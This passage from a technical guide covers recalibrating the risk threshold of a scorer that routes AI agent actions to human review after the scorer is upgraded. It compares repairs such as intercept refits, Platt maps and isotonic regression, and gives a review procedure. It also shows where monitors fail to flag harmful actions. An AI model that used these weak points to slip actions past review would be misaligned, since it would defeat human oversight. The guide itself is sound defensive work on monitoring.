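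Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, used a threshold with almost no margin. Their system makes a claim less specific until the model's confidence in it exceeds the threshold, which they set to bring the error rate as close as possible to the target. They chose thresholds on questions about a wide range of subjects and applied them to biographies. Averaged over five models, the error rate stayed roughly on target but was worse than on the original kind of question, according to a chart without exact figures. With so little margin, this result depended on the two sets of questions being similar enough.

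A company can build in a margin by aiming for a 5% miss rate when it can tolerate 10%, but the margin requires extra reviews every month. The company also can't know in advance how large the next shift will be.

Setting a separate threshold for each group protects against changes in the mix of groups. If the miss rate is within the limit for deletions, restarts and every other group, the overall miss rate is too, whatever the mix. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives a guarantee of this kind for a chosen set of covariate shifts. When Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in the test with more hard questions. The third exceeded it in 11% of trials because its confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right.

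When harm is rare, it is hard to collect enough harmful actions for every group. A 5% limit on the miss rate requires at least 19 harmful actions in each group, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%, and with only 19 the threshold must catch all of them. A company that treats ten tools as separate groups would need at least 190 harmful actions.

Labels from the new setting helped more than old ones. On ARC, a threshold based on 25 labelled questions let Llama answer nothing, because even if all 25 answers are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is still 11%. Llama answered 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro labels to the 500 new ones reduced the share of questions answered from 70% to 42%. Once a company has enough outcomes from the new setting, adding outcomes from the old one can make its threshold worse.

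The guarantees also apply only to harm as the labels record it. In *CARE*, GPT-5 provided the labels and the related GPT-5-mini provided the scores. When Bedi and colleagues simulated labels that missed the same unsupported sentences as the scores did, the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence rose to 27% in one collection. In the study by Salem and colleagues, random label errors made the thresholds stricter, because most answers were correct and so most of the errors marked a correct answer as wrong. For the company, the dangerous errors are harmful actions labeled as harmless, especially if a model similar to the scorer did the labeling.

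### Repairing the map: what clinical research found

Hospitals often use risk models that researchers developed on other patients or in earlier years, so clinical researchers have long studied how to update such models. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, a study of two models that predict early death after a heart-valve procedure, considers four options in order of how many numbers they estimate:

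1. Keep the model as it is.
2. Change only the intercept.
3. Change the intercept and the slope.
4. Re-estimate the weight of every predictor.

The third option applies Platt scaling to the old model's predictions. The fourth changes the scorer, which a user of a hosted model can't do.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows what each option does to a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. Changing only the intercept moved it from −0.995 to −0.983 and left the other weights unchanged. Changing the slope as well multiplied all the other weights by about 0.74. Full re-estimation changed each weight separately. The weight for injecting a sperm into the egg, compared with ordinary IVF, fell from 0.216 to −0.006, so a predictor that used to raise the estimate had almost no effect. The weight for male infertility changed sign. Adjusting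 the intercept and slope cannot make such changes, because patients who had the same old prediction still get the same new one.

The simple options are often good enough. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, and that full re-estimation never outperformed recalibration, although it often needed much more data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports that changing the intercept, the slope or both can often greatly improve calibration. It adds that a new intercept alone will typically not be enough if the original model came from a small sample, because such models tend to give overly extreme predictions.

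Clinical researchers also choose between the options with a formal test called the closed testing procedure. In the heart-valve study, it uses a series of likelihood-ratio tests to compare them and picks a more extensive update only if the data clearly support it. But in the study that compared updating strategies, the procedure did no better than routine recalibration.

These results come from models with known predictors and from outcomes that are usually more common than harmful agent actions. They support starting with a simple repair, but a new version of a language model can change the scores in ways that a simple repair can't correct.

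### Comparing repairs on one upgrade

In the scorer upgrade described earlier, the new version gives 0.25 to the 900 actions that used to score 0.40 and leaves all other scores unchanged. The old map was fitted to the month's data and has a slope of 1.17 and an intercept of −3.06. Suppose the company re-scores all 10,000 labelled actions, fits each repair to their outcomes, and reviews every action with a risk above 0.02.

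| Repair | Risk given to a score of 0.25 (true value 4%) | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, old map | 1.3% | 100 | 3,400 |
| New intercept | 1.5% | 100 | 3,400 |
| Temperature scaling of raw scores | 6.9% | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| New Platt map | 1.6% | 100 | 3,400 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.0% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| New raw cut-off, no map | – | 1,000 | 2,500 |

A new intercept and a new Platt map both fail, even with 10,000 outcomes. The true risk now jumps from 0.8% at a score of 0.20 to 4% at 0.25, and a smooth curve can't rise that steeply there and still fit the other scores. Temperature scaling fails in the other direction. It has no intercept, so it overestimates the risk at 0.20 as well, and that whole group goes to review.

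A formal test could miss the problem if it considered only the intercept and slope. Comparing the new Platt map with the old map gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 3.5, below the 6.0 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the company would conclude that the old map still fits. Comparing the new Platt map with the observed share at each score gives a statistic of about 32, which is far too large to be chance. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, likewise warns that simple updates are difficult when prediction errors differ across the range, and advises measuring a model's performance on new data before updating it.

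The example suits isotonic regression because there are many outcomes and only four scores. If the company had only 2,000 labelled actions, about 180 of them would have a score of 0.25, and about 7 of those would be harmful. In 7% of such samples, the observed share of harmful actions would fall below 2% by chance, and the company would let the group run.

After a change of agent or domain, refitting only the intercept can be enough. Keeping the pilot map's slope of 0.8 and refitting its intercept to the example month gives an intercept of −3.28 and a raw threshold of 0.32. The company then reviews 1,000 actions at the lowest possible cost of 2,500. Refitting the slope as well, to 1.17, would fit the outcomes better but wouldn't change any decisions.

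The next table gives the approximate number of outcomes each repair needs. The number for the intercept is calculated, and the 16 labels come from the transfer tests between domains. The other numbers are judgements, because the studies don't compare all the repairs on rare harm.

| Repair | Outcomes needed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | About 20 harmful actions fix the odds to within a factor of 1.5 | The slope or shape has changed |
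| Temperature scaling | Very few if outcomes are balanced, as in the tests with 16 labels | Harm is rare, so scores need a downward shift |
| New Platt map | More than for an intercept, with harmful actions spread over the scores | The shape has changed, or a small sample gives a nearly flat curve |
| Isotonic regression | Many on both sides of the threshold | Steps rest on a few actions and give risks of 0 or 1 |
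| New raw cut-off | Harmless actions alone for a false-alarm limit, harmful ones too for costs or a miss rate | It gives no probabilities, so a change in costs requires a new search |

Harmless cases are enough to set a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses them for security detectors, which developers retrain often because attacks change quickly. For every release, the method converts the detector's raw output to a fixed scale, on which a given number always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. Software that uses the detector's scores can then keep the same thresholds from one release to the next.

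A new cut-off can also be set without labels, by choosing the one that flags the same share of actions as before. This would work in the upgrade above, because the new version keeps the actions in the same order and the actions themselves haven't changed, but it would not work if the order changed. *Lev-3B* (2026), a study of a language model used to find anomalies in computer logs, tested several ways of adjusting a threshold to a new system's unlabelled scores. The adjustments changed how many cases the model flagged but did not fix the mismatch between systems.

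### A procedure for a scorer upgrade

The following procedure combines these results with the earlier ones on version changes. No study has tested it as a whole on agent actions.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Score the same actions with both versions | Evidence from ratings of papers, essays and prompts |
| Audit the anchor set | Evidence for the method, judgement for the limits |
| Choose a repair | Evidence from clinical models and ratings of answers, judgement for rare harm |
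| Reset the threshold | Mathematics, if new actions resemble the labelled ones |
| Send more actions to review in the meantime | Judgement |

The company first scores last month's 10,000 actions with both versions, which needs no new labels. The scores of 900 actions have moved from 0.40 to 0.25, so keeping the cut-off at 0.3 would reduce reviews from 1,000 to 100. The company also runs the old version a second time on the same actions. If only 20 actions cross the cut-off between those two runs, random variation can't explain the 900. After an unannounced change, the old version may no longer be available, but the company can still compare new scores with those in its logs.

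It then runs Zhang and Yang's anchor-set audit on the new version. The new version still ranks the anchors in the same order and separates the groups, but the anchors that used to score 0.40 have all crossed the cut-off, so the threshold needs repairing.

The company must use its judgement to set the audit's pass limits, and it should write them down before it sees the results. Chishti and colleagues propose setting fixed requirements for each kind of risk and blocking any update that fails one. For the company, one requirement might be that the new version flags every anchor that deletes a production database. The researchers ran each test prompt three to five times because the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They say they set their limits by intuition, and that strict limits may cause too many false alarms while lenient ones may hide serious failures.

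To choose a repair, the company re-scores its labelled actions and compares the old map's predictions with the outcomes at each new score. At a score of 0.25, the map predicts about 12 harmful actions, but 36 were harmful. Its predictions at the other scores still fit reasonably well, so the relationship between score and risk has changed shape, and the company should use isotonic regression or a new cut-off. If the predictions had been too low by a similar factor at every score, a new intercept would have been enough. If there are too few outcomes to tell these cases apart, the company has to use its judgement, and a cautious option is to fit a new intercept and also lower the threshold.

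The probability threshold stays at 2% because the costs haven't changed. Isotonic regression gives risks of 0.8% at a score of 0.20 and 4% at 0.25, and a straight line between them reaches 2% at about 0.22, which becomes the new raw cut-off. A company that has promised a maximum miss rate would instead re-score its known harmful actions and apply conformal risk control to the new scores. In both cases, the company should check the new cut-off on outcomes it did not use for fitting.

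The company has to test the complete decision rule, not just the threshold. Suppose it resets the threshold and then adds a condition that reversible actions never need review. Some harmful actions above the threshold will now run without review, so the miss rate it calculated no longer applies. Bedi and colleagues tested this by choosing one threshold correctly and then adding a second condition without recalculating. The average miss rate rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit in all five collections.

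Until the new threshold has passed its tests, the company can run both versions and review every action that either would flag. In the example, this takes 1,000 reviews a month, the same as before the upgrade, but the company also pays to run a second scorer.

If the old version is gone, the company can temporarily lower the cut-off, though this does not always save money. A cut-off of 0.1 would send 4,000 actions to review and cost 4,300 a month, compared with 3,400 for keeping the cut-off at 0.3. The extra 900 protects against a worse change. If 5% of the actions scored 0.20 were now harmful, keeping the cut-off at 0.3 would cost 9,700 a month, while the lower cut-off would still cost 4,300.

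These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If tired reviewers miss more, a large temporary increase in reviews may protect the company less than the figures suggest. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends reporting the load on human reviewers together with any drift after an update. The company could then see whether its reviewers are keeping up, and add staff or postpone the upgrade if they are not.
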